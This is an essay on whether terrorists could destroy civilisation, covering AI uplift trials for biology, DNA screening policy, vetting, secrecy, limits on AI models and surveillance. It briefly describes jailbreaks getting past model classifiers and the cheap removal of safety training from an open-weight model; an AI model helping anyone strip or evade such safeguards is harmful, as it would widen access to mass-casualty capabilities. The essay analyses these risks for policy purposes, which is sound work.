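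Terrorists could not plausibly get enough nuclear weapons of their own to destroy civilisation, but they might try to trick or provoke governments into using theirs. They would need to know a great deal about how governments behave, and the plot would probably work only during a crisis. Political and military leaders would also have to react as the terrorists hoped. Insiders could make such a plot easier, though Kallenborn and Ackerman think the locks on nuclear weapons probably prevent one person from launching a weapon alone.

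The second pathway is sabotage of something that protects humanity. In their example, astronomers find a large asteroid on course for Earth, and a terrorist delays the mission to deflect it until it is too late. He might need only ordinary explosives or a sympathiser on the staff. But this would work only if a large asteroid were already on course for Earth, and the large one that astronomers found in 2022 is not expected to cross Earth's orbit for centuries. If he disrupted a climate summit instead, governments could hold another.

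The third is systemic harm, in which an attack makes some other catastrophe more likely without the attacker intending it. A government might respond to a biological attack by banning research that scientists later need in a natural pandemic. It might spend so much on counter-terrorism that it neglects other dangers. It might also hastily remove the safety limits from a powerful AI system to hunt down the attackers.

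| Pathway | Does the attacker need to want the end? | Skill and resources | Need for the right circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Yes | Extraordinary | Lower for a disease, high for provoking a war |
| Sabotage | Usually | Often modest | Very high |
| Systemic harm | No | Modest to very high | Usually high |

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause harm on this scale in the near to medium term. People who want to destroy civilisation either lack the ability to attack it directly or would have to wait for a disaster that other people or nature had already started. Ackerman told the University at Albany that some people would certainly like to destroy humanity, but that "it's not something that I would lose sleep over at the moment" (Stone 2023, *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*).

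This is a careful judgement, but the two researchers call it preliminary and attach no number to it. It concerns extinction or the global collapse of civilisation. Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity dead is lower, so a disaster of that size must be at least as likely, and is probably more likely. The researchers made their judgement in 2023 and named AI among the advances that might lower the barriers considerably.

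Other experts were already more worried. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote Wickiser and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 that as genetic engineering spreads, the probability of meeting one or more engineered biological threats is "approaching certainty". They also cite the US National Academies, which reported several obstacles to making new microbes but thought most or all of them could be overcome in time. Student teams in an international competition already do work that only experienced staff in advanced laboratories could do several years ago. Sceptics answer that biologists still understand too little about how genes interact for anyone to design a disease with chosen properties.

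In an older Gizmodo article, *Yes, One Person Could Actually Destroy the World*, the Belgian reserve officer Philippe van Nedervelde said he feared clever individuals with a grudge against humanity more than al-Qaeda and, unlike Ackerman, had lost sleep over it. Much of his case depended on microscopic robots that nobody has yet built. The writer James Barrat told the magazine that neither one person nor a small team was likely to create an AI capable of catastrophe, because the work was closer in scale to building the first atomic bomb. His argument is reassuring about outsiders, but Kallenborn and Ackerman note that a radicalised computer scientist who already had access to the necessary machines would be better placed to do it.

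### What AI could do to the overlap factor

Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears that AI will give people who want to cause destruction the ability to do it. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he writes that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He adds that people who already have expertise may be able to cause more destruction than before.

How much the first of these would matter depends on how dangerous today's experts are. Suppose there are 80,000 experts, and AI gives the same ability to 800,000 untrained people, who want civilisation destroyed at the same rate as the general population, one in a million.

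| Overlap factor among experts | Expected attackers before | Expected attackers after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.808 | 101 times |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 11 times |
| 30 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.3 times |

The objection claims that almost nobody who wants to destroy civilisation completes the training needed to do it. If so, an AI that replaced the training would remove that protection. People who find the objection most convincing therefore have the most reason to worry about such an AI, if one exists.

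### Tests of knowledge

AI systems have done very well on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. According to the Hindustan Times, novices working with a model scored 28 per cent on one widely used set of such questions, which was more than the experts' average of 22 per cent but only about half the 55 to 61 per cent that recent models scored on their own.

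The novices' score comes from a larger experiment, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which compared novices who could use AI with novices who had only the internet. Accuracy on computer-based biology tasks was about 5 per cent without AI and over 17 per cent with it. The headline figure of 4.16 times is the increase in the odds of a right answer, while accuracy was about three and a half times as high. AI made no clear difference in one test, which asked for long written answers about virology.

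Some experts who test chatbots for AI companies have found the results frightening. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman told The New York Times that one chatbot answered questions he hadn't thought to ask (SFist, *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons*, 2026). The companies replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm. Unlike Relman, a novice also might not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

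### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on novices comes from an experiment in a real laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone, in four-hour sessions five days a week, on tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

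The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results favoured AI slightly. On the first core task, growing human cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they failed to finish. Using a statistical model of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it.

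The work proved so hard that few participants finished, which made the trial less informative than its designers had hoped. They had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Active Site, which ran the trial, notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result.

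Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, which fits the idea that people learn practical skills by watching. But in November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given wrong answers. They concluded that tacit knowledge was probably not the only barrier, and found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

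That weakens the trial as a guide to the present. Its participants used models from mid-2025, and wrong advice is the kind of obstacle that better models remove. More accurate advice may still not be enough for people who can't carry it out, and nobody seems to have repeated the trial with newer models. But the trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

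### What the developers have found

AI companies have run their own trials, mostly of written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest, which tested an unreleased Amazon model with 527 people who had little or no relevant training. Each person planned an imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear crime. Some used only the internet, some used the model from the start, and others made a plan without the model and then used the model to improve it. Experts marked the plans without knowing how each was made.

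The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the marking scale. They found it for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive substances, but not for the other three types. Biology showed the least uplift, though experts judged the model's teaching to be as good as a specialist's in 19 per cent of the biological plans. After Amazon changed the model, a repeat test showed no material uplift.

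Amazon had an interest in finding its own product safe, but it reported an unfavourable result, and several authors, including Ackerman, worked for an outside firm. The larger weakness is that nobody carried out the plans. A trial that RAND, an American research institute, ran with models from 2023 also tested only planning, and it found no significant benefit from AI.

The Amazon trial and the laboratory trial tested people with little training. Amazon's four imaginary criminals also had little money. Three were lone men with $7,500. The fourth, a smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs, had $75,000 and was only trying to move nuclear material across a border.

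*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that AI may help people with a basic university training in biology more than novices, because trained users can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues looked for such a pattern in the cell-growing task and did not find one, but their most experienced participants were still beginners.

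Someone with money can also pay for robots to do laboratory work that would otherwise need skilled hands. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how GPT-5, an OpenAI model, helped to design more than 36,000 experiments that Ginkgo Bioworks ran in a robotic laboratory. The project cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent. Ginkgo's scientists chose the problem, set the limits and improved some of the ingredients. The result shows what AI can do for a well-equipped company with expert staff, which is very different from what it can do for an amateur working alone.

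Models are also getting better at the judgement that laboratory work requires. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, describes a test of 100 routine tasks in which AI systems interpret raw experimental results. It reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, though models still fall short in some areas. If the improvement continues, an AI may be able to tell a beginner why his experiment failed, which until now he has needed an experienced colleague for.

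### Killing many people and ending civilisation

Nearly all of this evidence is about much smaller disasters than the end of civilisation. Most of Amazon's scenarios involved trying to cause 100 or more casualties, and Bostrom's threshold is 1.2 billion deaths, 12 million times as many. The participants in the laboratory trial were trying to make a harmless virus that scientists already knew how to make. Even the Spanish flu, which by the estimate in the Gizmodo article killed between 2.5 and 5 per cent of humanity, fell far short of Bostrom's 15 per cent.

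A novice who learned to copy an existing disease would therefore be very dangerous but unable to end civilisation. To do that, he would probably need a disease worse than any in recorded history, and there are no instructions for making one that an AI could explain to him. Somebody would first have to do original research, and the people best able to do it, with or without AI, are experts and well-funded organisations, which none of the trials tested.

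Novices pose a greater threat to civilisation if many smaller attacks could destroy it, as in Bostrom's story of the easy bombs. The motive rate for such attacks is higher, and the overlap factor may also differ, but reaching Bostrom's threshold would take 1,200 attacks that each killed a million people.

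## Restricting access to dangerous capabilities

The difficulty of making biological weapons and the expense of nuclear weapons have so far kept most people who want to destroy civilisation from acting. Nobody designed these barriers, and if AI and cheaper equipment lower them, governments and companies will have to decide whether to create others. They already restrict access to many dangerous things, mostly to prevent accidents and ordinary crime. The existence of people who want everyone dead matters to this decision only if it is a reason to restrict access further.

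### Why punishment isn't enough

In the simplest economic model of crime, a person goes ahead if

gain > p × s

where *p* is the chance of getting caught and *s* is how much the punishment would cost him. Take a burglar who would gain $10,000 from a break-in and would pay $100,000 to stay out of prison. He will stay at home if he thinks the chance of arrest is above one in ten. A government can discourage him by hiring more detectives or by lengthening sentences.

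Neither works on someone who expects to die in the attack. For him *s* is close to zero, so the threat would barely deter him even if he were certain to be caught. Liability, which makes people pay for the damage they cause, fails for a similar reason. Lawyers call a defendant "judgement-proof" if he is too poor to pay what a court awards, and everyone is judgement-proof against a claim for a billion deaths. Retaliation works only if the attacker values something that his enemies can destroy.

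The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished between deterrence by punishment, which threatens an attacker with harm, and deterrence by denial, which convinces him that he will fail. Denial can influence even people who don't fear death, because someone may be willing to die for a plan but unwilling to spend a year on one that won't work. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, dismantled its laboratories in 1990 because it expected a police raid. Denial can also stop people it fails to discourage, because they can't build a weapon without the materials.

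Restricting access to dangerous technology usually relies on punishing suppliers rather than the person who wants to misuse it. Someone who wants to destroy civilisation has to get materials, training or software from companies and institutions, which have money, licences and reputations to lose. Fines may therefore deter these suppliers even though they mean nothing to the buyer.

Many restrictions of this kind would make sense even if nobody wanted civilisation destroyed. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a web page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists both unintentional and deliberate misuse as risks of made-to-order DNA. The table roughly compares how much each reason for restriction supports some common measures.

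| Measure | Accidents | Ordinary crime | What the wish to end civilisation adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, protective suits and alarms | Strong reason | Little reason | Almost nothing |
| Locks and stock records | Some reason | Strong reason | A reason to watch trusted staff |
| Screening DNA orders | Some reason | Strong reason | A reason to include every supplier |
| Ending research that makes microbes more dangerous | Strong reason | Little reason | A reason to keep existing results secret |
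| Safeguards on AI models | Some reason | Strong reason | A reason not to let people download the most capable models |
| Testing people's intentions | Little reason | Some reason | Most of the case |

An attacker's motive mainly affects how complete a restriction has to be. A customer check that stops nine out of ten poisoners prevents about nine-tenths of the poisonings, which most people would call a success. But if eight people would each release a disease that ended civilisation, stopping nine-tenths of them leaves an expected 0.8 attackers and a 55 per cent chance of at least one. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* similarly argues that a system can work 99.9 per cent of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent person finds the gap.

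### Vetting people

In the United States, anyone who wants to work with the microbes and toxins on a federal list of "select agents" must first pass an FBI check. Congress introduced this requirement after the anthrax letters of 2001. The law excludes several groups, including fugitives, people with serious criminal convictions and people who have been committed to a mental institution. Approval lasts at most three years. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents must also judge whether each worker is suitable and keep watching for worrying changes.

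Bostrom suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in some other kinds of biological laboratory. Background checks are good at finding people with a record, but most of Aum's scientists would probably have passed one when they joined. Finding someone with no record would require a test of intentions, and the motive is so rare that even an excellent test would be wrong nearly every time it flagged someone.

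A hypothetical test catches 99 per cent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. If one person in a million is dangerous, testing a million people would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them and would very likely catch the one who is dangerous.

1. One person is dangerous, and the test has a 99 per cent chance of flagging him.
2. The other 999,999 are harmless, and the test flags 0.1 per cent of them, or about 1,000 people.
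3. The test therefore flags about 1,000 innocent people for each real case.

Someone flagged by this test still has a 99.9 per cent chance of being harmless. For half the people it flags to be dangerous, the test would have to flag only one harmless person in a million.

No court could imprison people on such evidence, but refusing someone a particular job is much less severe, and the test could be useful for that even though almost all its alarms are false. The table assumes that everyone capable of ending civilisation takes the test and that anyone it flags loses access.

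| People tested | Harmless people flagged | Chance of at least one attacker without the test | Chance with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 80 | 7.7% | 0.08% |
| 8 million | 8,000 | 99.97% | 7.7% |
| 80 million | 80,000 | Almost 100% | 55% |

Nobody has a test that would remove nearly all of a 7.7 per cent chance of disaster by barring only 80 people from a profession, though such a test would be well worth using. It is hard to see how anyone could develop one. To show that a test catches 99 per cent of dangerous people, researchers would need to try it on a large group of people known to be dangerous, and there are only a few dozen in history, many of whom are dead. If 8 million people were capable of an attack, a test that caught half of the dangerous ones would leave four expected attackers and a 98 per cent chance of at least one.

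A second test of the same quality would reduce false alarms to about one for each real case, but only if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. In practice, both would probably wrongly flag the same lonely, angry or eccentric people.

Vetting also depends on honest answers and on somebody reading the files. In 2011 a panel of specialists who had studied Bruce Ivins's psychiatric records concluded that his history should have kept him out of the army's anthrax laboratory. The information was available, but the army had not followed it up. The panel assumed that Ivins had sent the anthrax letters, which no court ever decided, but its criticism of the vetting doesn't depend on his guilt.

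The co-pilot who crashed a Germanwings airliner in 2015 had hidden his illness from his employer. French investigators found that a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash, and that nobody had told the aviation authorities. Pilots who fear for their licences have a reason to avoid doctors or lie to them. Stricter vetting strengthens that reason, so it could leave more people untreated in the jobs where they could do the most harm.

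### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order custom DNA from companies online. According to ChinaTalk, a company can compare the order with databases of dangerous microbes and toxins, check the customer, and then fill, delay or refuse it. Gammack, who heads one such company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a worrying match leads to questions about the customer, the institution and the intended use.

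Restricting access avoids much of the difficulty of testing people's intentions. Asking for part of a deadly virus is much better evidence of danger than having a bad temper, and a harmless scientist can usually clear up a false alarm by explaining her project.

The American rules on screening nucleic acid synthesis have changed several times. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them to voluntary guidance the government issued in 2010. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US agency for health emergencies, describes the first binding version, which applied to scientists with federal funding for the life sciences. In May 2025 an executive order required officials to revise or replace that version.

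The replacement policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains how it works. Scientists with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Violators can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy comes fully into force in October 2027.

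These penalties will probably work well on people with careers and institutions to protect. But the rules apply only to federally funded work, so they don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and someone working alone in a garage is unlikely to have a government grant. The policy is therefore better suited to an insider at a university than to the loner who appears in most discussions of the motive. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but nothing requires them to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

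王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays other concerns from some biosecurity specialists, as reported in the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but warned that a determined buyer could split an order among suppliers so that none would see all of it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that scientists can alter microbes without ordering DNA, and that laboratories already own many older machines, which manufacturers are encouraged but not obliged to replace. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money for all its new work.

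AI may also help people evade the databases. Gammack notes that most screening checks for resemblance to known threats, so it becomes less reliable if software can redesign a sequence while keeping its dangerous function. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes DNA and export controls as the main legal safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch, and warns that enforcement isn't keeping up as technical barriers fall.

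Congress could extend screening to every American supplier. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) summarises a bill, S. 3741, that would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers. The bill and a House bill, H.R. 10197, were still pending in November 2026. Many suppliers want such a law. Gammack calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system", in which a company that refuses a suspicious order may lose the sale to a competitor that fills it without checking.

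American law can't require every DNA supplier to screen orders, because about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers are in China, by ChinaTalk's count. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She also suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening without a treaty if they need it to sell to American customers.

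Even people working on screening do not expect it to be complete. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the biosecurity group Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030, which are that more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen orders and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure refers to the suppliers that screen, an order for a dangerous sequence sent to a random supplier would have a 72 per cent chance of refusal (0.8 × 0.9). A buyer who could try three suppliers without consequences would have a 63 per cent chance of finding one that accepted the order.

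Much therefore depends on what happens after a refusal. If the first supplier tells the FBI, the buyer may never reach the third. Sentinel Bio also wants companies and governments to leave some doubt about which suppliers would let an order through. That doubt could deter even someone who doesn't fear prison, because an early arrest would ruin his plan.

### Withholding information

Knowledge is much harder to withhold than DNA, which suppliers can refuse to send. Nielsen gives the example of Ted Taylor, whom he considers America's pre-eminent designer of nuclear weapons. Taylor told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a crude bomb, but that the method was so simple he didn't want to describe it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design himself. Learning that a simple method existed was enough to start him looking. The danger stayed small because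 the nuclear material was still scarce and tightly controlled.

Stopping publication can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too.

Secrecy has sometimes delayed dangerous technology, however. Szilard and Enrico Fermi kept quiet about their tests of graphite, which they needed for the first nuclear reactor. German physicists relied on a mistaken measurement of their own and chose heavy water, which was much harder to get. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the German project.

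The usual objection to keeping scientific findings secret is that someone else will discover them independently. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, separately altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out important details. The board accepted revised versions a few months later, and both papers appeared in 2012. If one team had kept its work secret, the other team's paper would still have made the result public.

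A newer approach is to prevent the research itself, so that there are no results to publish. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes a US policy of July 2026 that bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that could, for example, make a microbe more harmful or help it resist treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. Some borderline projects may go ahead after an independent review. The fear of a laboratory leak would justify much of this policy even if no scientist intended harm. The ban applies only to federal funding, though, so it can't stop a foreign government or a rich private laboratory from doing the same research.

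Bostrom thinks censorship is "at best a stopgap measure", because somebody else will eventually make the discovery. But he argues that the order in which technologies arrive can matter even if they all arrive eventually. Protective technologies should come before the destructive ones they protect against, or as soon afterwards as possible. He would therefore discourage research into cheaper ways of enriching uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for bombs that are easier to make. This argument is good where a defence is possible and somebody is working on it. There may never be a defence against nuclear explosions, in which case a delay only postpones the danger, though Bostrom notes that many people would prefer even that.

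### Limiting AI models

An AI company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests. It can also run separate programs, called classifiers, that check conversations and block some of them. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections of this kind, along with measures to stop anyone from stealing the model. It said it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction. Users keep finding wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past such safeguards. Stricter classifiers stop more jailbreaks but also block more biologists with good reasons for asking.

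Developers can try to avoid that problem through tiered access, which gives different users different versions of a model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a programme that would offer a less restricted version to vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences. To decide whom to trust, the company can check that a customer is a real institute, but it can't easily tell what each employee wants.

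All these limits require the company to keep control of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If the company publishes them, anyone can download and run the model, which is then called open-weight. The company can't monitor how people use their copies or take them back, and users can remove the safeguards by training the model further. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues reported removing the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

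Developers still mostly decide for themselves whether to publish a model's weights. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not forbid publication. Some developers test for the worst case before publishing. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology. They concluded that this version might be slightly better than existing open-weight models but did not greatly advance what was already available.

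Other researchers have tried to make open models safer by leaving dangerous material out of their training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that small models trained without certain biology texts resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. The models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, so the method offers less protection against someone who already has the right documents.

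Restricting the best closed models achieves less if open-weight ones soon catch up. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in general ability. If a closed model became able in January to guide a beginner through a dangerous project, an open-weight model without effective safeguards might be able to do the same in May.

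In Righetti's scenario, AI adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk of an engineered epidemic, so the four-month delay would avoid about 0.3 percentage points of risk. With his central estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is roughly 7,500 deaths avoided on average.

That is a large benefit for a few months' caution, but the risk afterwards is as high as it would have been without the delay, unless somebody has used the time to prepare. Four months is also a short time for a government to act. The new American screening policy was 15 months late and will take another 11 months to come fully into force.

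The four-month figure may not apply to dangerous biology. It describes general ability, and an open model could be further behind in a subject that its developers left out of its training, or closer in one they trained it on specially. The delay would be longer if the developers of open models also held back the most dangerous abilities. ChinaTalk notes that China's AI industry relies more on open models and has done worse at stopping its models from giving dangerous biological help, so American companies can't lengthen the delay in this way by themselves. It recommends that the American and Chinese governments discuss DNA screening, because screening puts little burden on AI developers in either country.

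Nielsen suggests an "AI danger tax", which would charge companies for the harm their models do, including open models. A tax could work because companies, unlike would-be destroyers, want to keep their money. But nobody could collect it after a catastrophe, so the government would have to charge for the risk in advance, somewhat as a carbon tax charges for future warming. That would require estimating a danger that experts can't agree on. Nielsen adds that open models can bring large public benefits, which a fair tax would have to account for.

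### The cost to research and medicine

Screening software itself is cheap, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists several free programs. The larger costs come from delays, lost sales and the staff who investigate flagged orders, all of which Gammack mentions. Other rules affect many more people. Mondaq reports that the July 2026 policy requires institutions with federal money to check all their life-science research, including projects nobody thought were dangerous.

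Restrictions can also slow the response to a natural disease. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19, and within days Moderna had settled on the design of its vaccine. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use, an average of 1.2 million a month. If the chance of another such pandemic is one in a hundred each year, a rule that delayed its vaccine by one month would cause about 12,000 deaths a year on average. That is more than the one-off saving of 7,500 lives from holding back an AI model for four months. Both figures are crude, but they show that a restriction with ordinary side effects can do more harm than it prevents.

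Supporters reply that good rules can be narrow and quick. One of Sentinel Bio's targets is to keep DNA cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get. In an open letter quoted in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, technology executives and scientists describe DNA screening as one of the most effective and least restrictive measures available. That seems right for screening, which lets most orders go ahead. The argument is less convincing for limits on whole areas of research, because nobody can name the drugs that such limits would stop scientists from discovering.

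Nielsen long believed that science does more good than harm and that governments should ban only particular bad products, such as leaded petrol or asbestos, not basic research. He now doubts that scientists should explore everything openly for ever, but admits he struggles to say what should replace that principle.

### Who keeps access

Restricting a technology leaves control of it to those still allowed to use it. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply DNA, so that individuals would not own machines to make it. Those companies would learn a lot about other people's research and could charge high prices. Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

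The open letter shows why motives are hard to judge here. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it. The AI executives may sincerely fear an attack, but the rule they support would fall mainly on another industry. The leaders of DNA companies signed as well. Their companies would bear the costs, but would no longer face competitors who save money by not screening.

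Governments are a greater worry. Controls on private buyers would not have affected the Soviet Union, which built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. If only a government or a few companies had the most capable AI, they might use it to make themselves impossible to remove. Torres counts permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so on that view a restriction meant to prevent one kind of catastrophe could help cause another.

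Governments can reduce this danger by licensing several competing organisations, letting outsiders inspect them, and applying the same rules to officials. But every new licence adds people who might misuse the technology, and inspectors need some access too, so governments can't minimise both dangers at once. Narrow restrictions are easier to defend because they give the people with access less of an advantage over everyone else. A company that blocks only dangerous biology can let everyone use the rest of its model, while one that withholds the whole model also limits its help with programming, law and business to a chosen few.

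### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Some critics suspect that an argument about the end of civilisation can justify anything. The expected harm of an event is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive today has an expected harm of eight lives. If someone also counts 10^16 people who might live in future, the expected harm rises to 10 million lives, and almost any restriction seems justified. In his 2009 dialogue *Pascal's Mugging*, Bostrom himself showed how this reasoning can go wrong. An unarmed mugger promises the philosopher Pascal such a vast reward that Pascal hands over his wallet, although he hardly believes the promise.

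The first reply is that the relevant probability may not be tiny. If one person in a million has the motive, an attack is almost certain once 8 million people could carry one out. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that 80,000 people will one day be able to kill 1.2 billion others. In that case, if one in a million still has the motive, the chance of an attack is 7.7 per cent. A restriction that prevented half of such attacks would save 4.6 million lives on average. It would lower the overall risk by about 0.4 percentage points, and people insure against events less likely than that.

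This reply depends heavily on its inputs. If the chance that such a weapon will ever exist is one in 100,000 instead of one in ten, and the motive rate is one in 500 million, the same restriction saves about one life on average. Nobody can rule out either set of figures, so supporters and opponents of a strict rule can each choose the set that favours their position.

The possibility of enormous harm can also be a reason not to restrict a technology. A restriction might slightly raise the chance of a lasting tyranny, or slow the research that would have stopped a natural plague. If a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is a reason to restrict a technology, the same chance that the restriction leads to extinction is an equally good reason not to.

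One way to avoid relying on such figures is to ask first how much a measure would reduce accidents and ordinary crime. Screening every DNA order is fairly easy to justify this way, since it costs little and would also hinder poisoners, extortionists and careless buyers. Testing every biology student for hatred of humanity would do little about accidents or ordinary crime, and it would turn away about 1,000 harmless students for each dangerous one. Only someone who trusted the higher estimates of the danger could think it worthwhile.

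## Surveillance, dissuasion and defence

Restricting access to a dangerous technology works only while someone can still withhold it. If the materials for a weapon are in every home and the instructions are online, governments have to protect people in some other way. They can watch everyone closely enough to stop attacks during preparation, reduce the number of people who want to attack, or make civilisation harder to destroy.

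### The case for watching everyone

Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Ending all technological progress would be nearly impossible, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Secrets leak, or other people rediscover them. Punishment doesn't deter the apocalyptic residual. Persuasion would have to work on nearly all of its members, since he estimates that halving their number would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk. That leaves preventive policing, which means detecting and stopping crimes before anyone commits them.

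Police who can see what everyone is doing can step in whatever the weapon or motive, whereas a ban on one material is useless if attackers can switch to another. Bostrom admits that surveillance works only if the preparations take long enough, are visible enough, and can be told apart from harmless behaviour. Police have much more chance of noticing five people who work for a year than someone who needs only an afternoon, and a biologist's illegal experiment may look exactly like a legal one. Even so, Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could deal with a considerable share of Type-1 vulnerabilities.

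He illustrates the idea with an imaginary "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's 18th-century design for a prison in which an unseen guard could watch any inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones facing all directions. Software examines the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only where other sensors cover them, as in most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate parts of the body, and other people and programs watch the freedom officers for signs of abuse.

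Bostrom calculates that governments could monitor the whole world for about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world economic output. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

False alarms would do less harm here than in the vetting of laboratory staff, because an officer could clear up most of them by looking. If the software wrongly flagged each person once every ten years, there would be about 2.2 million false alarms a day worldwide. At ten minutes each, about 46,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could check them all.

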